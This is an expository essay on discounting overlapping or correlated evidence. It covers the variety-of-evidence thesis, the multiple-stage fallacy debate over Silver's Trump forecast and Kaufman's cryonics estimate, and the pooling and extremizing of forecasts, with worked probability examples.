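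A single overall correlation isn't enough to work out how much to discount overlapping arguments. In the forgery case, the correlation between two figures looking bad is 0.12 if the company is in trouble and 0.55 if it is sound. The second correlation accounts for most of the discount, because it means the arguments are especially likely to be wrong together. Anyone estimating the overlap between arguments for a conclusion, or between the errors of experts, should ask how strongly they would be correlated if the conclusion were false.

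### Is more varied evidence stronger?

The values 22.1 and 8.8 would have been correct if the five bad figures had come from five unrelated spreadsheets, each with its own 60% chance of being genuine. In both cases, the five separate spreadsheets would be stronger evidence than the single one. More generally, according to what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things equal. The thesis was once close to a truism, but philosophers have since found exceptions.

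The best-known exceptions come from Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They compare two positive readings from one instrument with one positive reading from each of two instruments. An instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a *randomizer* that gives a positive reading with probability a, whatever the truth. When both readings test the same prediction of the hypothesis, two instruments are better exactly when

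1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

One instrument is therefore better when (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than a half, meaning that each instrument is more likely than not to be a randomizer that gives a negative reading.

In one example, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable (r), and an unreliable instrument gives random readings that are positive 20% of the time (a). The prediction comes true 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Two positive readings raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 80% if they come from one instrument, and to 77% if they come from two. An unreliable instrument would rarely read positive twice, so two positive readings from one instrument raise the chance that it is reliable from 20% to 76%. With one positive reading from each of two instruments, the chance that each is reliable rises only to 46%.

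The investor could be in the same position. Suppose each figure in a dummy file has only a 10% chance of looking bad. Five bad figures from one spreadsheet then have a likelihood ratio of 241, compared with 114 for five bad figures from unrelated spreadsheets. Here the shared assumption that the spreadsheet is real makes the arguments stronger together, because five figures from a dummy file would be very unlikely to all look bad.

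Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as randomizers. A systematically unreliable source, such as a badly calibrated scale, tends to repeat the same mistake. Claveau therefore assumed that an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer. On this assumption, two fully independent sources always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than two reports from one source. But sources can also be partly independent, as when two laboratories use different equipment but rely on the same theory. When Claveau allowed for partial independence, he found cases in which making two sources somewhat more independent weakened the evidence. These cases arose only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and he suggested they were a warning against using very weak sources.

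Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that this defence doesn't work once a hypothesis has several predictions to test. Evidence can then vary in two ways, by coming from different sources or by testing different predictions. They keep Claveau's biased sources and give an example in which a fairly good source is 75% likely to be reliable and, if it isn't, has a one-in-three chance of favouring the hypothesis. Each prediction comes true 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source on the same prediction leaves it at 79%, since the source was bound to repeat itself. But if the second report is on a *different* prediction, still from the same source, the probability falls to 67%. Two such unlikely predictions would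 rarely both come true even if the hypothesis is true, so the investigator should suspect the source. The chance that it is biased towards the hypothesis rises from 8% to 39% after one report and to 67% after two. The forgery case works the same way, except that every unreliable source favours H.

Even when two sources are independent, having both test the same prediction can support a hypothesis more than having each test a different one. In another of their examples, the hypothesis's probability rises to 85% if a second source confirms the first source's finding, but to 79% if it confirms a different prediction. Suppose a rare symptom almost proves that a patient has a disease, but most people with the disease never show it. A doctor who has one uncertain report of the symptom may learn more from having a colleague check it than from an equally uncertain report of another rare symptom.

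Claveau and Grenier estimated how common such reversals are by trying many combinations of numbers. Testing one prediction twice beats testing two different predictions in 28% of combinations when the source is the same, and in 18% when the sources are independent. Nobody knows how often real investigations match each combination, so these percentages are not probabilities. In their model, fully independent sources always beat a fully shared one, so the reversals come from testing different predictions and from sources that are only partly independent. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb with many exceptions.

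### A better measure of partial independence

Landes (2020) replied in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's cases of partial independence result from a faulty measure. Claveau's formula follows a curve from full sharing to full independence and gives negative probabilities at some points along it. For example, one set of numbers gives a −0.03% chance that one source is reliable while the other is biased towards the hypothesis.

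Landes instead interpolates linearly between full sharing and full independence. Two sources that are 90% independent are treated as having a 90% chance of being fully separate and a 10% chance of being reliable or unreliable together. Both probabilities in the likelihood ratio then change at a constant rate as independence increases, so the ratio never changes direction. Since full independence gives stronger evidence than full sharing in Claveau's model, any increase in independence strengthens the evidence, and his counterexamples no longer arise.

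This measure is also practical because it works even when forecasters are unsure whether their arguments share an assumption, as they often are. Suppose that the investor has five bad figures from five documents, that any fake is a forgery, and that there is a 10% chance that the documents all came from one person and so are all genuine or all forged. She should take a weighted average of the chance of five bad figures over the two possibilities, once assuming that H is true and once assuming that it is false, and divide the first average by the second. The likelihood ratio is then 5.3 instead of 8.8, and the probability of H is 84% instead of 90%. If the chance of a common origin is 50%, the ratio is 2.2 and the probability is 69%.

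Landes doesn't claim to have saved the thesis. He considered only two pieces of evidence and one alternative measure. Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples remain, as does Claveau and Grenier's fall from 79% to 67%, which involves no partial independence.

Results also depend on what counts as an unreliable source. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider medical studies whose sponsors want a drug to look good. A sponsored study reports success more often than an unsponsored one, whether or not the drug works, but its results still depend partly on the truth. In this model, repeating the same study is better than running an independent one when a sponsored study would have a higher likelihood ratio than an unsponsored one. That can happen if the sponsored study hardly ever misses a drug that works and only rarely reports success for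 one that doesn't. It can't happen in the forgery case, because a forged figure looks bad whatever the truth is, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

### Different subject matter is not enough

People usually judge whether arguments are independent by what they are about. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) call evidence *ontically independent* if it comes from different materials, assumptions or theories. They distinguish this from conditional independence, which is required for multiplying likelihood ratios.

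Evidence can look varied and still share a weakness. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which they saw with both electron and light microscopes and in samples prepared in several ways. Most scientists now think preparing the samples created the mesosomes. Stegenga and Menon say the different observations relied on a shared preparation technique.

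A conclusion can still be true when the arguments for it share a weak point. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacterium into another, including chemical analysis, the effects of enzymes, and molecular weight. Critics pointed out that all six tests used samples purified in the same way. They argued that these samples could have contained up to 5% protein undetected, and that the protein might have caused the transformation. The objection was reasonable, but the transforming substance was DNA.

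Scientists can't avoid every shared theory, and Stegenga and Menon don't think they need to. They say a theory as well established as wave optics can be treated as certain. That is sensible for wave optics, but the example of the investor who was 99% sure of her spreadsheet shows that an assumption may have to be very close to certain before we can treat it that way.

More surprisingly, they point out that evidence can be ontically independent and still not be conditionally independent. Suppose a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each trait. Each clue therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of La Jolla, and multiplying the ratios gives 2.25, or a 69% probability that the murderer is from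 La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have *both* traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the correct ratio for the two clues together is 0.5 and the probability is 33%. The hair and blood tests share no important assumption, so checking the laboratory's methods would not reveal the problem. The detective has to know how often the traits occur together in each group of suspects.

Stegenga and Menon admit that this example is contrived, but they give another that is easier to imagine. Two drugs each improve a patient's chances, but together they form a lethal toxin. A nurse reports that the patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports that the patient is receiving the other. Either report alone would be good news, but the two together are very bad news.

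Conditional independence has to hold both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The second requirement is especially hard to meet, because a hypothesis can be false in many ways. Stegenga and Menon discuss the philosopher Jonah Schupbach's argument that one piece of evidence may favour a rival explanation that also predicts another piece. In Sinick's startup example, a bubble was such an explanation.

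Ngo's six arguments for AI safety differ in content but could still tend to be wrong together, and a forecaster needs to know whether they do before combining them. Stegenga and Menon doubt that scientists can usually establish conditional independence, even for experimental evidence.

### When the sources talk to each other

Many of these models are *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which each variable has a table of probabilities and arrows to the variables that directly depend on it. Pilditch and colleagues used them for the thunderstorm example, but argue that these networks have problems when the sources also talk to each other, as people usually do.

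One practical difficulty is that a listener seldom knows who has spoken to whom. Exact calculation also becomes impossible in large networks, and standard Bayesian networks don't allow the arrows to form a loop, as they would if two friends influenced each other. Some simulations of how opinions spread avoid these difficulties by having each person treat their sources as independent, but the simulated people then count the same evidence more than once and become too confident.

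Pilditch and colleagues illustrate what they think is a deeper problem by adding a third friend, Danny, who has spoken to both Alex and Jessie. The listener now hears only from Danny. Whoever builds the network has to specify how he responds to what the others tell him. Here, he has a 70% chance of predicting a storm if both friends do, 50% if they disagree, and 30% if neither does. If he predicts a storm, the probability of one rises to 57% whether Alex and Jessie heard one forecast or two, so the network doesn't give his prediction less weight when they shared a forecast.

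That result depends partly on the numbers in the example, where each friend who predicts a storm adds 20 percentage points to the chance that Danny will predict one too. If Danny instead predicted a storm whenever both friends did and never otherwise, the network would give the same figures as when the listener heard from the two friends directly, 82% for separate forecasts and 76% for a shared one. So a network can sometimes account for overlap earlier in the chain.

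The network still can't calculate what Danny *should* do with the reports, because the table only describes what he does with them. If he discounts his friends' agreement because he suspects they heard the same forecast, someone has to choose the size of that discount and enter it in the table, but the network was supposed to calculate the right discount.

One remedy Pilditch and colleagues suggest is for people to pass on details along with their conclusions. If three neighbours each say only that someone saw a bear, a listener may count three sightings, but if all three say that John saw it on Tuesday at 10pm, the listener knows they are reporting the same sighting.

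## Multiplying the stages of a long argument

A shared assumption can also make a conclusion look *less* likely than it is, when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a conjunctive argument as if the steps were unrelated. Yudkowsky counts this as part of the *multiple-stage fallacy* and advises against the whole method. Others think the method is fine if people use it carefully.

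### The chain rule

Nobody disputes the mathematics. For a forecast with four stages, A to D, the *chain rule* of probability gives

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

This is exact, and as *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out, it doesn't assume that the stages are independent. Independence is assumed only when someone replaces P(B given A) with P(B). The product can then be too high or too low. For example, a politician who has to win both a very conservative state and a very liberal one may have an even chance in each but much less than a 25% chance of winning both.

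*Odds Law* (2026), which is about solving hard problems in steps, gives limits on the chance that every stage succeeds, however the stages depend on each other. That chance can't be higher than the chance for the weakest stage, or lower than 1 minus the sum of the stages' chances of failure. Six stages at 90% each therefore have a joint chance between 40% and 90%, with 53% if they are independent. If six stages are each estimated at 50% without regard to the others, the joint chance could be anything from 0 to 50%, because the lower limit formula gives a number below zero.

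People have long agreed that it is a mistake to multiply the probabilities of stages as if they were independent when they aren't. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* illustrates this with the Sally Clark trial. The newer dispute is about forecasters who know this and try to avoid the mistake.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, lists the stages Silver thought Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination (0.5⁶ is 1.6%).

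Trump won the nomination. Silver had raised his estimate slowly, and Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that it was still only 12–13% in early January. Even that was higher than the six-stage calculation implied. If Trump had already passed two stages by then, the remaining four at 50% each would have given him a 6% chance.

Yudkowsky wrote *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* in March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's numbers for the last two stages implied a 25% chance. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate the previous August might have been reasonable, but he objected to the 25% and blamed three habits for errors of this kind.

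One problem is a failure to condition each stage's probability on success in the earlier stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had asked how well Trump, as he looked in the summer of 2015, would do at collecting delegates. The right question was how well Trump would do if he had already got through four stages that Silver expected him to struggle with. Knowing to ask this may not be enough, because in Yudkowsky's view people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

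Forecasters also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages are optional. Including an unnecessary stage at 50% cuts the forecast in half. Yudkowsky didn't think this mistake had mattered much in Trump's case. The Arbital entry disagrees a little, because Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place.

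The last habit is a preference for middling probabilities. The market's 74% meant something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without a market to support them, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who know that things people call 90% certain often happen less than 90% of the time. But a forecaster who avoids such figures can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add more stages. Such a forecaster is underconfident about each stage and therefore, as one participant in the discussion noticed, overconfident that the whole event won't happen.

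Silver's forecast is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because events with a 2% chance do happen. Comparing the 25% with the market's 74% isn't quite fair either. The 25% was an average over every way Trump could have passed four stages, including narrowly, while the 74% reflected how he had actually done. An average of 25% is compatible with 74% after a commanding run.

Sam Wang, who ran an election-forecasting site at Princeton, offered a rival explanation. He thought the polls had pointed to Trump for a long time, and in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) he agreed with Silver's admission that he had "acted like a pundit" instead of building a statistical model. An earlier piece on the same site, *Did data journalism lose*, argued that Trump could have been recognised as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that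 the six stages had committed FiveThirtyEight to the wrong path. If that is right, Silver's 50% figures were bad guesses to begin with, and multiplying them more carefully would not have corrected them.

### How a common factor changes the product

Bad guesses aren't necessary, though. The product can be badly wrong even when 50% is the correct figure for every stage taken alone.

Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong, and nobody can tell yet whether they are. A strong candidate passes each of six stages with probability 0.95, and any other candidate passes each with probability 0.45. Before the race starts, the chance of passing any given stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50%. But each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, which raises the chance of passing the next stage.

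| Stages passed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the candidate is strong | 10% | 19% | 33% | 51% | 69% | 82% |
| Chance of passing the next stage | 50% | 55% | 62% | 71% | 79% | 86% |

The product of the bottom row is 8.1%, five times the 1.6% from using 50% throughout. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 68% chance of passing the last two, compared with 25% under Silver's method. The 68% is close to the market's 74%, but these numbers are only an illustration, so the match isn't evidence about Trump. A one-in-ten chance that the forecaster has misjudged the candidate is enough to produce a gap as wide as the one Yudkowsky noticed. The 8.1% is not far from the 10–12% that Wang discusses as the probability Silver should have started with.

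A forecaster who knows about conditioning can still adjust the estimates too little. In the same example, if the forecaster moves each estimate only half as far from 50% as the table requires, the sixth stage gets 68% instead of 86%, and the other estimates are closer to their correct values. None of these estimates looks foolish, but their product is 3.9%, less than half the correct answer.

An easier way to get the right answer is to multiply separately for each kind of candidate and then average the results, as the investor did with her genuine and fake spreadsheets. A strong candidate contributes 0.1 × 0.95⁶, or 7.4 percentage points, and any other candidate contributes 0.9 × 0.45⁶, or 0.7. About nine-tenths of the chance of winning therefore comes from the candidate being strong, which the forecaster thought only 10% likely.

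A LessWrong commenter gave an extreme example. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue ones in a row is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest must be. Multiplying together a one-third chance for each draw would instead give a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point.

### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's worst example was a blog post about cryonics, which he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, wrote it to work out whether to spend about $300 a year to have his body frozen after death. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he decided he would pay if the odds of being revived were better than 1 in 33. He then listed about thirty things that could go wrong, including botched paperwork, the collapse of society, and nobody in the future wanting to run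 his mind on a computer. The writer Gwern records the resulting chance of success as 0.2%. In a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, the average estimate was 18%.

Kaufman asked other people the same questions. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, he reported answers from passengers on a bus home from a LessWrong meetup. The overall estimates ranged from odds of 1:2 to his own 1:1500. Much of the disagreement was about whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. Kaufman gave a 95% chance that they don't, and the others gave between 0 and 60%. If he had used one passenger's 33% and changed nothing else, his answer would have been about 1 in 110. An advantage of working in stages is that it shows where people disagree, which a single overall number from each passenger would not have shown.

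Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (March 2016). He first objected that his probabilities had been conditional from the start. He had explained in a footnote to the 2011 post that each one assumed everything above it on the list had gone well. The collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics company are obviously linked, so his figure for bankruptcy was the chance that the company fails even though society survives. He had also tried to imagine being at the later stages. For instance, he thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a civilisation able to scan a frozen brain would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

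He could think of only one alternative route that was at all plausible, which was reviving the body itself. The chemicals that protect the body from ice damage are toxic, and he put the chance of reviving it under 0.1%. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work, had set his threshold before doing the calculation, and would have signed up if the result had been above it.

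He conceded that his first version had included so many entries for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later reduced. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprises and respond as you would to real ones. He called this "a real downside" of such models and a reason to take their predictions less seriously.

A reply to Yudkowsky's post shows how serious that second concession is. On Kaufman's figures, there was about a 3% chance that everything would go well through decades of storage. If it did, there would probably be a reason, and the simplest is that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Someone would then be much more likely to have developed the technology for revival, and people would be more likely to want to use it, so nearly all of Kaufman's later probabilities of failure should be lower. He had accounted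 for the links he could name, such as the one between society and the company, but an industry's success would affect almost every item on the list. The commenter thought it would be daunting to condition each of thirty estimates on all the ones before it.

Kaufman's general case for the method rested on *conversion funnels*. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a process, such as buying something from a website, by estimating the share that gets through each step. He said that this does much better than guessing the overall rate. That is believable, but it makes the method look more reliable for one-off forecasts than it is. If 100 of 1,000 visitors put something in their basket and 40 of those 100 pay, the 40% is measured only among people who had already filled a basket, so it is already a conditional probability. One-off forecasts lack such data. Silver had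 no record of past candidates like Trump who had reached the fifth stage, and nobody has a record of people revived from freezing.

Experienced forecasters also seem to work in stages. One participant in the discussion had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran forecasting tournaments, and recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody thought it inaccurate. This is only one person's recollection, but it counts against Yudkowsky's claim that people should give up the method altogether, since these forecasters had earned their reputation by predicting accurately.

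Several people also disliked the name. They couldn't tell whether the fallacy was analysing an event in stages or making the mistakes Yudkowsky listed, and they worried that critics would call any staged estimate fallacious without finding an error in it. One LessWrong commenter joked about a "fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. He thought the errors were all in the numbers people put into the rule, because they treat optional stages as required or fail to imagine what they would have learned by the time a later stage arrives. The Arbital entry is more cautious than Yudkowsky's original post, describing the fallacy as "purported" and the problem as "alleged".

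Critics of the method can end up using it themselves. One commenter argued that a forecaster who splits an event into six stages has only an 8% chance of avoiding a serious underestimate. He gave the forecaster a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50%, then multiplied these together. But a forecaster who handles the early stages well is probably skilled, and so will handle the later ones better than average. An underestimate at one stage can also cancel an overestimate at another.

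### Why conditioning is so hard

Some links between stages are easy to spot because they are facts about the world, such as a candidate's strength or a company's finances. Another LessWrong post, from 2023, argued that the more troublesome links are in the forecaster's head. People estimate apparently unrelated stages with the same few rules of thumb. Someone who believes that institutions usually muddle through will give a low probability to each stage of a disaster, whether the stage concerns engineers, regulators or voters. If the early stages happen anyway, the rule of thumb is in doubt, and every later estimate that came from it should change. But a forecaster who tries to condition will usually picture the particular events, such as a regulator missing a warning, and leave the general belief untouched. (The post looked for signs of shared rules of thumb in the answers of people who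 had reviewed a staged estimate of AI risk by Joseph Carlsmith, but its author put almost no trust in the result.)

The same post also noted that people often build a staged estimate because somebody else thinks the event is likely. When a stage that the forecaster doubted comes true, this is evidence against the forecaster's view and for the view of whoever expected it. The post compared this to a trader who loses money betting on a different company on each of three days. Even if the reasons for the three bets were unrelated and the trader has no idea what went wrong, it would be sensible to hesitate before betting against the market on a fourth company.

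Suppose a forecaster gives each of six stages a 50% chance, a rival gives each 90%, and the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's model is the right one. If the first four stages happen, that 10% should rise to 54%, and the forecaster's estimate for the fifth stage should be about 72%. The probability of all six is 6.7% at the start, again several times the 1.6% from multiplying six 50% chances together. The stages could be otherwise as unrelated as the trader's three companies, but the forecaster's estimate for each one depends on whose model is right.

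This makes conditioning harder than a reminder to "assume the earlier stages happened" suggests. Forecasters can at least try to picture a strong candidate. It is much harder for them to work out what they would believe after being wrong four times, because they would have to reason like a rival whose reasoning they don't accept and may not even understand.

Still, none of this shows that staged estimates are too low *on average*. Showing that would require a track record of such estimates, which the participants in the debate didn't have. Kaufman noted that Yudkowsky had offered two examples, one of them Kaufman's own, and asked readers for more.

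### Adding up routes

An estimate of the chance of succeeding at every stage is also an estimate of the chance of failing at one or more of them. Kaufman, for example, listed thirty ways to fail, any one of which would be enough. If a calculation like his underestimates the chance of success, it therefore overestimates the chance of failure.

Yudkowsky had already made a similar point in the 2012 discussion of Kaufman's estimates. He called the list a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick", because people assign more total probability to a category when it is divided into smaller parts. He said he could make cryonics sound almost certain to succeed by lumping all the failures into one or two items and splitting the ways of succeeding into finer and finer ones. Another commenter calculated that people who refuse to go above 99% for any step can't give a hundred-step process more than a 37%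 chance of success, while people who refuse to go below 1% for any route must give at least a 63% chance that one of a hundred independent routes works. Someone else replied that unpacking also counteracts the tendency to overlook ways in which plans go wrong, and that it would be better to unpack both success and failure than neither.

Any argument that an outcome is likely because it could happen in many ways is open to the same mistake. Kaufman gave the example of a person who says the chance of a war is 50%, and then, when asked separately, says the chance of a war with Russia is 50% and the chance of a war with China is also 50%. These answers contradict each other unless the two wars could only happen together.

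Overlap between routes adds a further error. Suppose a bridge will open late if any one of six problems occurs, and each has a 10% chance. Adding the chances gives 60%, which is right only if no two problems can occur together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 47%. But perhaps there is a 10% chance that the contractor is incompetent, in which case each problem has a 55% chance, and otherwise each has a 5% chance. Each problem still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of a late opening is now 34%, because the problems are concentrated in the few projects with incompetent contractors.

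People rarely write this sum down. More often they call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", list some routes and leave the listener thinking it must be likely. The exaggeration is then harder to catch than one in a product of stages, where the numbers are stated and can be criticised. Twenty independent routes with a 0.5% chance each make an outcome about 10% likely. If the listener feels that each route must be at least 5% likely, the same calculation gives at least 64%.

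Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a century of small risks to argue this point against a blogger who had estimated the danger from AI in five stages. Someone estimating whether humanity will survive a hundred years of superintelligent AI might consider one year at a time, have no particular idea about 2093, and settle on a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving it. Repeated for every year, that estimate makes catastrophe 63% likely over the century. The blogger had said explicitly that he was conditioning each stage on the earlier ones. He had also said that his stages were unlike Silver's, in which a Trump who had passed the first three would very likely have passed the rest. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but not that saying "I am conditioning" is enough. He objected above all to falling back on a vague, general-purpose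 uncertainty at each step, because someone who chooses to imagine a specific sequence of events needs a specific reason for each probability.

People who think disaster is likely can make the error too. In a later dialogue on LessWrong between two fictional characters, a pessimist argues that about two dozen things will change when AI systems become more capable than humans, and that nobody will manage to prepare for all of them on the first try. The optimist asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If the true chance of handling everything is 90%, the average chance for each of 24 conditional steps has to be about 99.6%. If each step gets 95%, which sounds generous, the total drops to 29%. The optimist points out that the same reasoning could have "proved" that image generators would never work, because they would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour all right. Those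 problems turned out to have a common solution. A listener to the dialogue objected that developers could fail at images repeatedly while they improved, and that the pessimist's point was that they won't be able to do this with dangerous AI. To answer the charge of fallacy, the pessimist has to explain why the 24 problems wouldn't be solved, or missed, together.

### Telling a sound estimate from an unsound one

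The number of stages is a poor guide to an estimate's reliability. Good records from a ten-step website can produce an excellent estimate, and Silver went wrong with six stages. The source of the later probabilities matters most. A forecaster can multiply with confidence if they come from cases that reached the later stages, but an estimate that relies on imagined probabilities needs checking, and the debate has produced several ways to check it.

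The most useful check is to work out what the estimate implies about the future and ask whether you believe it. In August 2015, anyone could have pointed out to Silver that, on his numbers, Trump would still be a 3-to-1 underdog even after getting through Iowa, New Hampshire and the winnowing of his rivals. Silver might have stood by that, or he might have realized that he would rate such a candidate's chances very differently. Answering one vivid question like this is easier than adjusting six estimates by the right amount.

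Estimating again with different divisions helps to detect a preference for middling numbers. If a forecaster gives 80% to a whole stage but 90% to each of its four parts, the parts multiply to 66%, and one of the answers has to change. The forecaster also needs to estimate and add the chance of reaching the outcome without passing through the listed stages. If the staged route has a 2% chance and other routes add 3%, the other routes matter more than any refinement of the stages. Kaufman put the chance of other routes at less than 0.1%, which is open to dispute but easier to defend than leaving the term out.

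A forecaster who can name a factor common to all the stages, such as the candidate's hidden strength or a rival's better model, can calculate the product under each possibility and average the results. Often the forecaster can't say how strong the factor is, and the result depends heavily on the strength assumed. With no common factor, six stages at 50% give 1.6%. With a one-in-ten chance of a strong candidate, they gave 8.1%. If the candidate were equally likely to have a 95% or a 5% chance of passing every stage, each stage taken alone would still be 50% likely, but the chance of passing all six would be 37%. A forecaster who doesn't know which of these cases is closest to the truth should report the range, from 1.6% to 37%.

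## Combining forecasts from people who know the same things

Overlapping information also causes trouble when someone combines forecasts from several people, even if each of them has reasoned perfectly. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Somebody will flip it tomorrow. Two forecasters each watch one flip today and see heads, and each correctly concludes that tomorrow's flip has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. If they watched the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3, because between them they have seen only one head. If they watched different flips, it should be 3/4. (By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of another head after a run of n heads is (n + 1)/(n + 2).)

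Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2, and multiplying the two ratios would give an even higher answer, 4/5. But both flips come from the same coin, so they aren't conditionally independent given tomorrow's result. If tomorrow's flip will be tails, the chance of one head today is 1/3, but the chance of two is 1/6, not 1/9. If it will be heads, the chance of two heads today is 1/2. The correct likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore 3.

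*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) describes a similar case. A coin is drawn at random from a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each sees one flip land heads and says 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined forecast should be 4/5, because the flips are independent given which coin was drawn.

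In all these cases, both forecasts are 2/3, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can give the right answer every time.

### Linear pools, logarithmic pools and extremizing

*Pooling* turns several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. The *linear pool* is the ordinary average of the forecasts p₁ to pₙ:

linear pool = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The *logarithmic pool* averages the forecasters' log odds. If L₁ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) is the first forecaster's log odds, and so on, then

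L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

and the pooled probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

An average can't fall outside the range of the forecasts, so both pools give 2/3 for the coin even when the forecasters saw different flips. *Extremizing* moves the pooled forecast further from where the forecasters started:

extremized log odds = L₀ + k(L − L₀)

Here L₀ is the log odds before anyone saw any evidence, which is 0 if the event started at 50%. Setting k to 1 changes nothing. Setting it to n adds up everyone's evidence in full, which is correct if the evidence is conditionally independent. The right k is 1 for two people who saw the same flip, about 1.6 for different flips of Neyman's coin, and 2 for different flips of the coin from the basket. According to Neyman, a 2014 analysis by Satopää and others found that k = 2 worked well on real forecasts.

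Suppose that three forecasters give an event probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Rule | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 20% |
| Logarithmic pool | 9.4% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized away from 50% with k = 2 | 1.1% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized away from a base rate of 5% with k = 2 | 17% |

The last two rows use the same rule and the same k, but move the forecast in opposite directions. If the forecasters started at 50%, a pooled forecast of 9.4% means their evidence counts against the event, but if they started at 5%, it counts in favour. Many extremizing formulas push the forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and so assume a starting point of 50%. For rare events, this can move the forecast the wrong way.

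The linear and logarithmic pools differ mainly in how they treat very low and very high probabilities. Neyman imagines a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and finds nothing, another looks under the second and finds nothing, and each divides almost all their probability equally between the two beds they haven't checked. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 95%. A confident "no" from one forecaster can sharply lower the logarithmic pool's result, which helps if the forecaster has looked under the bed but not if they are overconfident. If the most sceptical of the three forecasters in the table had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool would have stayed at 20%, but the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 9.4% to 2.2%.

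### How overlap sets the amount of extremizing

Statisticians have often justified averaging forecasts by assuming that every forecaster estimates the same true probability with random error. Satopää and colleagues think this implausible and propose a *partial information model*, in which forecasters differ because they know different things. In this model, many small pieces of evidence point for or against an event, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees the total of some of the pieces and gives the correct probability given that total.

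In the simplest version, each of n forecasters has a share d of all the information, and any two have a share s of theirs in common. The best pooled forecast then comes from averaging the forecasts and multiplying the result by

g√(1 − d) / √(1 − gd), where g = n / (1 + (n − 1)s).

The model converts probabilities to a scale taken from the normal curve, which behaves much like log odds. Suppose two forecasters each have 30% of the information and both say 70%. The pooled forecast should be 70% if they have the same information, 77% if they share half of it, and 92% if they share none.

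The last figure is higher than the 84% that comes from multiplying likelihood ratios. In this model the pieces of evidence add up to produce the outcome, as votes do in an election. Someone who knows two separate parts of the total can be surer of the outcome than someone who has seen two independent symptoms of the outcome. It can therefore be right to extremize more than conditional independence would imply.

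Satopää and colleagues proved that, unless all forecasters have the same information, a pooled forecast of this kind is more likely than not to need extremizing. Extremizing won't necessarily improve a particular forecast. They expect it to help more when the group is large and diverse, and less when its members collaborate, share resources or face a very hard question.

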